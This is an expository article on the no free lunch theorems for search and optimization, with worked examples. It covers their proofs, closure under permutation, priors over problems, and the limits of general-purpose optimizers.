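# No Free Lunch Theorems and the Limits of General-Purpose Optimization

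## Search problems, search algorithms and how they are compared

The no free lunch theorems are mathematical results about procedures that search for good solutions or learn from examples. In the best-known version, every search algorithm, including blind guessing, has the same average performance when every possible problem gets equal weight. David Wolpert and William Macready of the Santa Fe Institute named the results in 1995, after the saying that there is no such thing as a free lunch. The theorems are now a standard reference in optimization and machine learning, and writers have invoked them in disputes about scientific method, biological evolution and the possible power of artificial intelligence. The conclusions they support depend on how one defines a problem, an algorithm and good performance.

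### Problems

Suppose a baker has a new oven and wants to find the best temperature for one kind of loaf. The dial has six settings, from 160 to 210 °C in steps of ten. These settings are the **search space**, X, which is the set of candidate solutions. Each setting has a score out of ten, which the baker would give to a loaf baked at that temperature. The **objective function**, f, maps each setting in X to its score in a set of values Y, here the whole numbers from 0 to 10. It is also called a "cost function" or "fitness function".

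In this literature, each objective function is a separate problem. A different dough would give a different set of six scores, and so a different problem on the same search space. Each score can take 11 values, so there are 11^6 = 1,771,561 possible problems on this search space. In general, a finite search space with |X| points and |Y| possible values has |Y|^|X| objective functions, which grows exponentially with |X|.

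The baker can find out a score only by baking a loaf. This is **black-box search**, in which the searcher learns about f only by evaluating it at chosen points. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) explains that such an algorithm cannot look inside the function, for instance by using its gradient (the direction in which it rises most steeply). *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) extends the idea to people who have the function written out in front of them. Its example is the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest tour through a given set of cities. Someone who runs the same program on every list of cities behaves as if they knew only that they had a travelling salesman problem to solve.

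Some methods, such as branch and bound, build a solution up from partial solutions and estimate how good each part is. The theorems concern methods that instead evaluate complete candidates and use the results to choose which to try next.

### Algorithms

A search algorithm uses the points evaluated so far, and their values, to choose a new point to evaluate. Wolpert writes the record after m evaluations as a data set d^m of m pairs (x, f(x)). Formally, a search algorithm is a function that maps any such record, including the empty one, to a point of X not yet in the record. Running the algorithm means applying this function to the empty record, evaluating f at the point it returns, adding the new pair to the record, and repeating.

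Very different procedures fit this definition. Exhaustive enumeration goes through X in a fixed order and ignores the scores. Random search also ignores the scores, and draws each new point with equal probability from those still untried. Hill climbing uses the scores. One version for the oven starts at 200 °C, then always tries an untried neighbour of the best setting so far, starting with the cooler one. If both neighbours have already been tried, it tries the coldest untried setting.

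In this example, the true scores from 160 to 210 °C are 3, 5, 8, 7, 4 and 2. The three methods then run as follows, though the run shown for random search is only one possibility.

| Loaf | Enumeration | Hill climbing | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 °C: 3 | 200 °C: 4 | 210 °C: 2 |
| 2 | 170 °C: 5 | 190 °C: 7 | 170 °C: 5 |
| 3 | 180 °C: 8 | 180 °C: 8 | 190 °C: 7 |
| 4 | 190 °C: 7 | 170 °C: 5 | 160 °C: 3 |
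| 5 | 200 °C: 4 | 160 °C: 3 | 180 °C: 8 |
| 6 | 210 °C: 2 | 210 °C: 2 | 200 °C: 4 |

The same theory covers deterministic and randomized search algorithms. *Fundamental Limitations on Search Algorithms* (Radcliffe and Surry, 1995) treats the seed of a pseudo-random number generator as an extra input to the algorithm, which is deterministic once the seed is fixed.

The ban on revisiting points is a more serious restriction, because most search programs in use do revisit them. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, Wolpert and Macready (1995) delete the repeats from an algorithm's run and count only distinct evaluations, arguing that these are usually what costs money. Radcliffe and Surry think this understates the problem. Checking each new point against every earlier one takes longer as the record grows, so programs have good practical reasons to allow repeats. A change that reduces repeats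 could therefore improve a program on all problems at once, a modest general improvement that the theorems do not rule out.

### Performance

A **performance measure** is a function that assigns a number to the list of values an algorithm has collected. McDermott gives two examples, the best value found so far and the mean of all values found so far. After three loaves, enumeration and hill climbing have the same best value, 8, but hill climbing has the higher mean, 6.3 compared with 5.3. A third measure counts the evaluations needed to reach the best setting. In this example, enumeration and hill climbing both need three, while random search needs 3.5 on average because the best setting is equally likely to be tried at any of the six positions in the order.

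All these measures depend only on the collected values, which Radcliffe and Surry make part of the definition, so computing time does not count. A rule that takes a week to choose each loaf scores the same as one that chooses instantly, provided that both choose the same loaves. This is a fair comparison for the baker, or for an engineer whose every evaluation is a crash test, but a poor one when evaluations are quick and choosing is slow.

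### Priors and biases

The hill climber in the table did well because neighbouring temperatures had similar scores, which the definition of an objective function does not guarantee. In most of the 1,771,561 ways to score the dial, the scores vary erratically from one setting to the next, so the score at 190 °C does not help predict the score at 180 °C.

A baker who expects smooth scores has a **prior**, a probability distribution over problems held before seeing any data. Wolpert writes it as P(f) and points out that people usually have one without stating it. For example, specialists on the travelling salesman problem have spent decades fitting their algorithms to a P(f) that nobody has written down.

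An **inductive bias** is whatever makes a learner favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. If a loaf baked at 200 °C scores 4 and one baked at 190 °C scores 7, these scores fit both a function that rises to 8 at 180 °C and one that falls to 0 there. The hill climber tries 180 °C next, which improves the score only if the first function is the true one.

Part of the bias can come from how the candidates are described rather than from the algorithm. If six arbitrary symbols replace the temperatures on the dial, "the next cooler setting" no longer means anything. Radcliffe and Surry therefore distinguish the search space from its representation, the encoding on which the algorithm's moves act. They had tested the effect on the travelling salesman problem by running identical algorithms on four encodings of the same tours. Most of the algorithms did better on encodings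 in which fixing some components of a tour left less variation in its length.

### Regular and irregular functions

Smoothness is one kind of regularity. A broader notion covers every pattern that a computer program could exploit. The **Kolmogorov complexity** of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, relative to a chosen programming language. A string of a thousand binary digits in which 01 repeats five hundred times has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a thousand fair coin tosses, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, almost certainly has a complexity of about a thousand bits, since no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it. Changing the language changes the complexity by at most a constant, because a program in one language can run in another with a fixed-length translator in front of it.

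Irregular strings are far more common than regular ones, as can be proved by counting. There are 2^n binary strings of length n. Shortening one of them by more than k bits requires a program of fewer than n − k bits. There are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1 binary programs that short, and each outputs at most one string. So fewer than 2^(n−k) of the 2^n strings, or fewer than one in 2^k, can be shortened by more than k bits. For example, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than twenty.

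The counting argument also applies to objective functions, because a function on a finite search space can be written as a table of its values, and the table as a string. Suppose the candidates are all strings of 20 binary digits and each has the value 0 or 1. The table is then 1,048,576 bits long, and for more than 99.9 per cent of these functions, no program that outputs the table is more than ten bits shorter than the table itself. An average that weights every function equally is therefore almost entirely over functions with no usable pattern. The main dispute over the theorems is whether such an average is relevant to the problems people actually have.

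### Where the theorems came from

By the early 1990s, general search methods had become popular, many of them copied from nature. Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, breed new candidates from the better ones and add random mutations. Simulated annealing, modelled on the slow cooling of a solid, takes random steps through the search space and accepts some that lead to worse solutions, but fewer as the search goes on. Radcliffe and Surry acknowledge that such methods had produced impressive results on hard practical problems. They complain that the theory lagged behind, and that much of it dealt with arbitrary black-box problems, where they thought there was nothing to find.

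The first published result of this kind concerned concept learning, in which a program sees labeled examples and has to label new ones. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that good performance in some learning situations comes with an equal amount of bad performance in others. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995) accepts the law but objects that it is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Wolpert's papers on learning came out in 1996 but had circulated earlier. Wolpert describes Schaffer's article as building on a preprint of his work, though other accounts credit Schaffer with an independent proof.

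Wolpert and Macready first issued their no free lunch results for search as a Santa Fe Institute report in February 1995, and published the journal version, "No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization", in 1997. In between, Radcliffe and Surry offered a more accessible proof, which drew on arguments Radcliffe had made since 1992 and gave representations the central role. They wrote that the results "demonstrate the futility of trying to construct universal algorithms, or universal representations."

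The 1995 report criticizes a working habit more than any named claim, although people often describe the theorems as a reply to claims that one evolutionary or annealing method was the best in general. Wolpert and Macready observe that researchers took a method of this type and ran it "with little or no modification" on any function in a wide class. They call the confidence behind this "blind faith". They argue that an algorithm performs well only to the extent that somebody has put knowledge of the function into it.

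Wolpert and Macready's report also disputes the argument that a program modelled on evolution will search well because evolution has produced well-adapted organisms. An observer of nature sees only the current generation, which selection improves almost by definition. An engineer wants the best candidate found at any time in the search, which is a different performance measure. Nobody knows how natural selection compares with other methods by that measure, because nobody has observed another method at work. For all anyone knows, breeding only the least fit might have produced better organisms at some point, at least if the environment had stayed fixed. This is a sound point about missing evidence, but it gives no reason to expect that breeding the least fit would have worked.

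McDermott counted more than 7,000 citations of the 1995 report and the 1997 article together by February 2018, and reports that some authors rank the result with Gödel's incompleteness theorem while others dismiss it as trivial. Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, their introduction to a reprint of the 1997 article, remark that when a new method wins on a set of benchmark problems, its win shows that it does worse than average on everything outside the benchmark. This is true if "everything" means every possible function, weighted equally. Whether it matters to an engineer depends on whether she will ever need to optimize any of those other functions.

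Radcliffe and Surry asked researchers to specify a class of problems, develop an algorithm on a few randomly chosen members of the class, and compare it with other algorithms on new members, instead of tuning algorithms on one small fixed suite of problems. Wolpert and Macready likewise advised starting from the features of the function at hand and building the algorithm to suit them. The best programs for the travelling salesman problem are designed by hand specifically for it, and generic annealing or genetic methods cannot compete with them.

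Yet generic methods often work well enough on problems their inventors never had in mind. McDermott suggests that they may already be specialised, unintentionally, to the sort of problem people want to solve. A general-purpose optimizer is a single procedure meant to perform well on many kinds of problem without being redesigned for each. If McDermott is right, it would succeed because those problems share something that most possible functions lack. This leaves open in what sense, if any, an optimizer can be general.

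## The no free lunch theorem for search and its proof

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search algorithms that never revisit a point perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally, so none is a better general-purpose optimizer than the others. One of their illustrations compares hill climbing with hill descending, which moves to the worst neighbour instead of the best. Even when the goal is to find a maximum, the two have the same average performance over all objective functions, and random search does just as well.

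### The theorem

Let the search space X and the set of values Y both be finite. Run an algorithm a on an objective function f for m evaluations, and write down the values it finds in order: y₁, y₂, …, y_m. P(y₁, …, y_m | f, m, a) is the probability of getting exactly that list. If a is deterministic, the probability is 1 when a produces the list on f and 0 when it does not. The theorem is that for any two algorithms a and b, any number of evaluations m and any list of values,

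Σ_f P(y₁, …, y_m | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(y₁, …, y_m | f, m, b).

Σ_f is a sum over all |Y|^|X| objective functions. For a deterministic algorithm, it counts the functions on which the algorithm produces the list, and this count is the same for every such algorithm. In the oven example, enumeration's first three scores were 3, 5 and 8, and it starts with those scores on 1,331 of the 1,771,561 possible functions. Hill climbing also starts with them on 1,331 functions, though mostly different ones.

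If two algorithms produce any given list equally often, they also produce any given performance score equally often, whatever the measure. The theorem therefore implies that their results have the same distribution as well as the same average.

### The proof

A deterministic algorithm chooses its first point, x₁, before it has any data, so x₁ is the same for every function f. For the algorithm to observe a given list of values y₁, …, y_m, f must satisfy f(x₁) = y₁, and exactly 1/|Y| of all functions do.

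On all of these functions the algorithm now has the same record, the single pair (x₁, y₁), so it moves to the same second point, x₂. This point is new, and nothing so far restricts the value there. Exactly one in |Y| of the remaining functions therefore has f(x₂) = y₂. The same argument applies at every later step. After m steps, the number of functions left is

|Y|^|X| ÷ |Y|^m = |Y|^(|X|−m).

The algorithm does not appear in this expression, which completes the proof for deterministic algorithms. A different algorithm would pick different points and so keep different functions, but the same number of them. For a randomized algorithm, the count is the same for every seed, so averaging over seeds does not change it.

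The argument works because, under the uniform average, the value at an untried point is independent of everything found so far. Suppose the hill climber has baked at 200, 190 and 180 °C and recorded 4, 7 and 8. There are 1,331 possible functions that fit this record. At 170 °C, 121 of them have a score of 0, 121 have a score of 1, and so on up to 10. The same is true at 160 and 210 °C, so the rising scores are no reason to try 170 °C next.

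Thomas English (1996), in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*, extended the result to any prior under which the values at different points are independent draws from one distribution. The equality also holds over some smaller sets of functions. English first explained the result as "conservation of information", but in a preface he added later he withdrew that account and treated the theorem as an elementary result about sampling. He also claimed there that the points an algorithm selects are statistically independent of the values it finds at them. This is too strong, because the hill climber's third setting depends on its second score. The proof requires only that each new value be independent of the record before it.

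The theorem makes some difficult averages easy to calculate. For example, an elaborate genetic algorithm's best score after three loaves, averaged over all 1,771,561 functions, must be the same as for enumeration. For enumeration, it is the average highest of three independent scores from 0 to 10, or about 7.7. Wolpert and Macready propose such figures as benchmarks. If an algorithm's best score rises no faster than the uniform average, its user has little reason to claim that it suits the problem.

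### Three points and two values

The smallest interesting case has three points (A, B and C) and two values (0 and 1), which gives eight functions. The aim is to find a 1. A fixed-order algorithm tries A, then B, then C. An adaptive algorithm starts at B. If it finds a 1 there, it tries A and then C, and if it finds a 0, it tries C and then A.

| f(A), f(B), f(C) | Fixed order: values found | Evaluations to first 1 | Adaptive: values found | Evaluations to first 1 |
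|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | none | 0, 0, 0 | none |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 11 | | 11 |

Each algorithm needs 11 evaluations in total on the seven functions that have a 1, an average of about 1.57 per function. Radcliffe and Surry give a similar table for three fixed orders, with the same totals.

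The totals are in one respect an easy test, because adapting cannot affect them. Every value before an algorithm's first 1 is a 0, so even an adaptive algorithm follows a single order up to that point. The lists of values are a harder test, because the adaptive algorithm's second point depends on its first value. Its column still contains each of the eight possible lists exactly once, as the fixed-order column does.

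### What each assumption does

The proof divides a finite number of functions into equal shares. Wolpert and Macready defend the restriction to finite X and Y by pointing out that digital computers represent every number with a limited number of bits, typically 32 or 64. If X or Y is infinite, there may be no way to weight every function equally, and a proof would first need a new definition of "the average over all problems."

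The step from x₁ to x₂ fails if the algorithm can return to a point it has already tried, because the record already contains that point's value. In the small example, an algorithm that tries A twice before moving on to B and C needs 14 evaluations in total instead of 11. Radcliffe and Surry point out that, averaged over all possible encodings of the candidates, algorithms differ only in how often they revisit points.

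The theorem also measures effort only by the number of evaluations. If computing time matters, the fixed order has the advantage, because it spends no time choosing points. The calculation that an adaptive algorithm does between evaluations doesn't improve its performance under a uniform average. English's *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* concludes that for the vast majority of functions, nothing beats visiting many points as fast as possible.

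Finally, performance must depend only on the values observed. Suppose the baker pays for electricity and subtracts the bill from the score. An algorithm that starts at the cold end of the dial then beats one that starts at the hot end, on average over all functions, because the bill depends on the setting. Performance can also depend on values that the search never observed, as in some games. *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, by Wolpert and Macready, sets out a wider framework for search that includes such cases.

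English points out a further assumption that usually goes unstated. An optimizer chooses points to evaluate and then reports a result, but the theorem compares only how optimizers choose points. It assumes that they all use the same rule to select a result from their recorded evaluations. A program that reported the worst candidate it had found would do badly on almost every problem, and no theorem implies that it would make up for this on other problems.

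### Problems that change during the search

Wolpert and Macready's second theorem concerns objective functions that change during the search, as when a delivery company looks for good routes while traffic builds up. The search begins with some function f₁, and before each later evaluation a transformation turns the current function into another one. The transformations must be one-to-one on the set of all functions, so that two different functions never turn into the same one. Otherwise the changes could drive every problem towards a few functions that happened to suit a particular algorithm.

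This time the average is over all one-to-one transformations, with f₁ fixed. These transformations turn a given function into each of the |Y|^|X| functions equally often. After a single change, every function is therefore equally likely, and earlier values give no information about later ones. All algorithms thus have the same average performance from the second evaluation onwards. The theorem excludes the first evaluation because an algorithm may start at a good point of f₁.

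Wolpert and Macready prove the result for two ways of scoring an algorithm. The first uses the value each candidate had when the algorithm evaluated it. The second re-evaluates all the candidates under the final function, which makes sense if they remain in use, as old delivery routes might.

The result fails if the problem always changes in the same known way. In Wolpert and Macready's counterexample, the function shifts steadily, as if a faulty thermostat moved every score one setting up the dial after each loaf, with the score at the top setting moving to the bottom. A baker who also turns the dial up one setting each time gets the same score for every loaf, so her best score after three loaves averages 5 over all initial functions. A baker who turns the dial down each time gets three independent scores, so her best averages 7.7. This difference does not depend on either baker knowing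 anything about the initial function.

### The geometric reading

The prior P(f) over problems need not be uniform. In that case, the probability that algorithm a produces a given list is

P(y₁, …, y_m | m, a) = Σ_f P(y₁, …, y_m | f, m, a) P(f).

This sum is an inner product, calculated by multiplying two lists of numbers term by term and adding the results. One list is the prior, with one entry for each function. The other is a profile of how the algorithm behaves on each function. Expected performance has the same form.

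The table above gives two such profiles. On the seven functions that have a 1, the fixed-order algorithm's evaluation counts are 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the adaptive algorithm's are 2, 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 1. If every function has probability 1/7, both inner products are 11/7. If A never has a 1, only the first three functions can occur. When these are equally likely, the fixed order needs 2.33 evaluations on average and the adaptive algorithm 1.33. If A always has a 1 and the last four functions are equally likely, the fixed order needs 1 evaluation and the adaptive algorithm averages 1.75.

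Wolpert and Macready interpret this geometrically, treating each list of numbers as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every function. The uniform prior lies along the diagonal. For a given list of values, a deterministic algorithm's profile consists of zeros and ones, and by the theorem every such profile has the same number of ones. The profiles therefore have the same length and make the same angle with the diagonal, so they lie on a cone around it. A non-uniform prior points away from the diagonal. The algorithm most likely to produce a desirable list of values is the one whose profile is closest in direction to the prior.

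The picture explains how some algorithms can be reliably good in practice although all perform equally under a uniform average, but it is less helpful for building such an algorithm. Wolpert and Macready concede that deriving the best algorithm from a given prior often appears to be quite difficult, and that even finding a plausible prior for a problem is often hard. They see some promise in random-field models, which express P(f) explicitly.

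### Head-to-head comparisons

Two algorithms with equal averages can still perform differently on individual functions. In the table, the adaptive algorithm finds a 1 sooner on three functions and the fixed order on two. Their averages are equal because the fixed order is two evaluations faster on the function 1, 0, 0, while the adaptive algorithm is never more than one evaluation faster.

Wolpert and Macready call this a **head-to-head minimax distinction**. It exists when one algorithm beats another by some margin on at least one function, and the other never beats it by that margin on any function. A user who wanted above all to avoid a heavy defeat would choose the fixed order here. An observer can also use the asymmetry to identify the algorithms. If two searches of the same unknown function took one and three evaluations, the search that took three must have been the adaptive one, because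 the fixed order never takes three when the adaptive search takes one.

Radcliffe and Surry compare algorithms by number of wins instead of by margin, and find that the results can be circular. A third algorithm, which tries C, then A, then B, beats the adaptive algorithm on three functions and loses on two. The adaptive algorithm beats the fixed order A, B, C three to two, and that order beats the third algorithm three to two. Counting wins therefore cannot rank the three.

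It is unclear how much these distinctions matter. Wolpert and Macready proved that such distinctions exist, using an example with three points and three values, but wrote that nothing was known about how common they are. They also proved that the asymmetry disappears if the two algorithms visit no points in common, as when two hill climbers start far apart. Two short searches of a very large space will often not overlap, so the asymmetry may occur mainly in small spaces and long searches.

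### What random sampling can achieve

English shows that algorithms can perform well even if none beats random search on average. Suppose that random search draws candidates from X, with every point equally likely at each draw. The probability that one draw misses the best 1 per cent of points is 0.99, so the probability that n draws all miss is 0.99^n. For n = 299 this is just under 0.05, so random search has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a point in the top 1 per cent within 299 evaluations.

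The calculation does not depend on the size of X, so it applies even when X has more points than the Earth has atoms. It also does not require an average over functions. English credits J. L. Breeden with the version that ranks all the points of one function from worst to best, breaking ties arbitrarily, and this version holds for every finite function separately. By English's figures, 921,029 draws are enough to reach a more demanding target, the top 0.001 per cent, with a probability of 99.99 per cent.

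If only one point has the best value, random search without repeats is equally likely to find it at any step, so it needs (|X| + 1)/2 evaluations on average. A problem with 100 yes-or-no decisions has 2^100 candidates. Evaluating half of them at a billion per second would take about 20 trillion years.

On some sets of problems, no algorithm can do better than this. A "needle in a haystack" function has one good value at a single point and the same bad value everywhere else. If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, every algorithm must try half the points on average, because each failure rules out only one point. English observes that these functions, the hardest to optimize, are also the simplest non-constant functions. A short program can describe one completely. The guarantee about the top 1 per cent is useless on a needle function, because every point in that group except the needle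 is as bad as the rest.

A high rank does not ensure a good value. In a travelling salesman problem with many cities, most tours are about equally long and far longer than the best, so a tour in the top 1 per cent may be scarcely shorter than an average one. The typical function, by contrast, has no pattern that could help a search or hide the good points, and its values are spread evenly over the whole range, so a high rank usually does mean a good value.

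English also considered a single fixed function and counted the orders in which an algorithm could visit its points. For a function on 2^32 points, about 4.3 billion, he calculated that roughly 0.99999^1,000,000, or 0.0045 per cent, of the orders fail to reach the top 0.001 per cent within the first million evaluations. If each order corresponds to about as many programs as any other, almost every optimizer finds good values quickly on a function of this size.

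English later added a caveat to his claim that such functions are easy. A program that computes one has to be about as long as the full table of its values, so the program is unlikely to exist physically unless the search space is small. For 100 yes-or-no decisions, the table would have about 10^30 entries.

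## Which sets of problems the theorem covers

The proof above averaged over every possible function, but algorithms can also tie over much smaller sets. In the table for three points and two values, three functions have exactly one 1. To find it, the fixed order needs 3, 2 and 1 evaluations and the adaptive algorithm needs 2, 1 and 3, so each needs six in total. If A never has the 1, only two of these functions remain, and the adaptive algorithm needs three evaluations in total while the fixed order needs five.

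### Closure under permutation

A permutation of X rearranges a function's values among the points of X. A set of functions is **closed under permutation** if every such rearrangement of a function in the set is also in the set. The three functions with a single 1 form a closed set, because moving the 1 always gives one of the three. Ruling out a 1 at A leaves two functions, which do not form a closed set, because swapping the values at A and C turns 0, 0, 1 into 1, 0, 0, the function that was ruled out.

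In the oven example, the true scores of 3, 5, 8, 7, 4 and 2 can be arranged along the dial in 720 ways, and the resulting functions form a closed set. A constant function forms a closed set by itself, since rearranging equal values changes nothing.

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved the general result in *The No Free Lunch and Problem Description Length* (2001). When every function in a set is equally likely, all algorithms that never revisit a point have the same average performance, on every performance measure, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's outputs among its inputs always gives a function in the set. Researchers call this result the sharpened no free lunch theorem.

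The theorem shows more precisely where a winning algorithm must lose. In *New Insights about No Free Lunch*, Whitley (2004) considers an algorithm that beats a rival on a set of benchmark problems. The rival must then do better, on average, on the functions needed to close the set under permutation. For example, if hill climbing beats enumeration on the baker's true scores, enumeration does better on average over the other 719 arrangements of the same six scores.

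### The proof in both directions

Suppose an algorithm tries all six oven settings. Its list of results is some arrangement of the six scores. Two different functions cannot give the same list. The algorithm starts at the same setting on both and moves to the same next setting as long as the scores agree, so identical lists would mean identical scores at every setting. The 720 functions therefore give 720 different lists, and since only 720 lists are possible, each occurs exactly once.

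This is true of every algorithm, so all of them produce the same collection of lists, even if each list stops after m evaluations. Any closed set consists of one or more complete families of this kind, so all algorithms tie over it. As with the original theorem, the tie does not extend to algorithms that revisit points. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) states the sharpened theorem with this restriction.

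For the converse, suppose that a set contains a function f but lacks one of its rearrangements, g. Let one algorithm try the points in a fixed order, and record the list of values it finds on f. Some second fixed order produces this same list on g and on no other function. Suppose the performance measure is 1 for this list and 0 for any other. The first algorithm then scores 1 on f, while the second scores 0 on every function in the set because g is missing, so the two algorithms do not tie.

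That measure is contrived, and the theorem does not guarantee a difference on any measure that a user cares about. It also does not guarantee that two particular algorithms will differ. In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, Igel and Toussaint (2004) therefore write that a "Free Appetizer" is only possible when a set is not closed under permutation, not guaranteed.

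### Unequal probabilities

The sharpened theorem still assumes that every function in the set is equally likely. For an arbitrary prior, Igel and Toussaint found that all algorithms tie exactly when any two functions that are rearrangements of each other have the same probability. Functions with different collections of values can have different probabilities. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) calls such a prior "block uniform". Igel and Toussaint credit Streeter's *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold* (2003) with deriving the condition independently.

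Suppose that, in the three-point example, each function with one 1 has a probability of 25 per cent, each function with two 1s has 5 per cent, and the function with three 1s has 10 per cent. The fixed order and the adaptive algorithm then both need 1.8 evaluations on average to find a 1. The proof treats each family of rearrangements separately. Algorithms tie within a family, and they still tie when every function in it is weighted by the same probability. If f and its rearrangement g had different probabilities, the two fixed orders would have different expected scores, P(f) and P(g), under the contrived measure from the previous proof.

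English's earlier condition, that the values at different points are independent draws from one distribution, is a special case of the new one. Under independence, the probability of a function is the product of the probabilities of its values, which does not depend on their order. The new condition also covers priors in which the values are not independent. For example, a baker who knows that the six scores are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, but has no idea which belongs to which setting, can rule out a second 8 after finding the first. She can therefore work out when to stop baking, but she has no reason to try one untested setting before another.

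When algorithms tie in this way and n of the |X| points are good enough, every algorithm needs (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations on average to find one of them. The baker, for example, needs 2.33 loaves on average to find either of the two best settings. If 1% of the points in a large search space are good enough, the average is about 100 evaluations.

### How rare closed sets are

Igel and Toussaint also counted the closed sets, a result that first appeared in their earlier paper *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. A closed set must contain either all the rearrangements of a function or none of them, so choosing a closed set means choosing which complete families to include. There is one family for each way of specifying how many points have each value, which makes C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|) families, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction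 of all non-empty sets of functions that are closed is therefore

(2^C(|X|+|Y|−1, |X|) − 1) / (2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1).

With two values, the number of 1s determines the family. This number ranges from 0 to |X|, so there are |X| + 1 families.

| Points in X | Closed sets | All non-empty sets | Fraction closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 15 | 7/15, or 47% |
| 3 | 15 | 255 | 1/17, or 5.9% |
| 4 | 31 | 65,535 | about 0.05% |

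For the oven, with six settings and 11 possible scores, the fraction is roughly 1 in 10^530,882. Similarly, Igel and Toussaint point out that a prior chosen at random satisfies their condition with probability zero, because the condition requires many pairs of probabilities to be exactly equal.

These figures do not show that real problem sets fall outside the theorem, because the count treats every set of functions as equally likely, and people do not choose problem sets at random. Anyone who rejects a uniform average over functions as unrealistic has the same reason to reject a uniform average over sets of functions. Igel and Toussaint acknowledge that the number of closed sets grows rapidly even as their share shrinks, and that the sets important in practice might be among them.

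A set can also fail to be closed without giving any algorithm a useful advantage. Removing one function from the baker's 1,771,561 destroys closure, but the average best scores of any two algorithms over the rest still differ by less than a hundred-thousandth of a point. If a separate coin toss decides whether each function is included, the average best scores of two given algorithms after three loaves typically differ by a few thousandths of a point. Most of the sets in the count resemble this random one, so their lack of closure has almost no practical importance.

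### Why structure breaks closure

Igel and Toussaint's better argument is based on how people describe problems. An engineer usually knows which candidates are neighbours and expects the objective function to respect this in some way. A permutation of X can separate neighbours and bring distant points together, so a rule about neighbours will rarely hold after every permutation.

A limit on steepness is one such rule. Suppose the best and worst settings on an oven dial are never next to each other. The baker's scores obey this rule, since the best score, 8, is at 180 °C and the worst, 2, is at 210 °C. Swapping the scores at 190 and 210 °C puts the 2 beside the 8, which breaks the rule. Rearranging the values can break the rule for any function with at least two different values, provided that some points are neighbours and others are not. So no non-empty set of such functions can both obey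 the rule and be closed.

Limits on the number of local optima, the points better than all their neighbours, work similarly. The baker's scores have one peak, at 180 °C. The same scores have three peaks when arranged as 5, 3, 8, 2, 7, 4, so a set that contains the true function and allows at most two peaks is not closed. A limit has this effect only if it excludes some rearrangement of a function in the set. A limit of three peaks would exclude nothing on a six-point dial.

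Igel and Toussaint's extreme case is the parity function on binary strings, which is 1 if a string contains an even number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Two strings are neighbours if they differ in one digit. Changing any digit changes the function's value, so half of all strings are local minima when the aim is to minimize. Excluding functions with this many local minima from the set of all functions is enough to break closure.

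The structure can be limited to part of the problem. If the baker also has to choose among ten brands of flour that have no natural order, smoothness in temperature alone still rules out some rearrangements.

An algorithm still has to exploit such a rule to gain from it. Whitley describes Christensen and Oppacher's SubMedian-Seeker, which does this when minimizing functions along a line. It first samples points to estimate the median value. Whenever a point is better than the median, the algorithm tries a neighbour next; otherwise it draws a new point at random. It beats random search when few better-than-median points are followed along the line by a worse-than-median one. An average of at least six points for each peak or trough is enough. Theorems about closure cannot establish whether practical problems usually have this sort of regularity.

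### Short descriptions are not enough

The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* quotes Schumacher, Vose and Whitley's conclusion that no free lunch results do not depend on whether the set of functions is compressible. Although nearly all possible functions are patternless, they rejected the inference that algorithms can tie only over sets of patternless functions.

The theorem covers the set of needle-in-a-haystack functions, even though each has a short description. The set is closed under permutation, because rearranging the inputs only moves the needle, which gives another needle function.

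If all N points have different values, however, a closed set must contain at least N! functions. Just telling these functions apart takes about log₂(N!) bits on average, which grows in proportion to N log N. For 20 binary digits, N is 1,048,576 and the average description is at least about 19 million bits long. Whitley notes that the result still holds, up to a constant factor, if only a fixed fraction of the values are different.

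This explains how Streeter could prove that no free lunch fails over a set of functions when their description length is "sufficiently bounded". For example, one line of code can describe the function that maps 20 binary digits to the number they represent, but most rearrangements of that function need millions of bits. The set of all functions with short descriptions therefore includes this function but excludes most of its rearrangements, so the set is not closed. The needle functions are an exception because every rearrangement of one is about as simple as the original. Priors that favour simple functions raise the same issue, but they make most of the rearrangements less probable instead of excluding them.

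### Ties between a few algorithms

Closure ensures that all algorithms tie, but a user may want to compare only two or three. Whitley and Rowe (2008) showed that a few chosen algorithms can tie on what they call a **focused set**, which can be much smaller than a closed set. In the smallest case, two algorithms tie over two functions.

If one baker works up the dial from 160 °C and another works down from 210 °C, the first gets the true scores in the order 3, 5, 8, 7, 4, 2 and the second gets them in reverse. If the scores along the dial are reversed, the bakers swap lists. They therefore tie over these two functions on any performance measure, even though the two are only part of the closed set of 720 functions.

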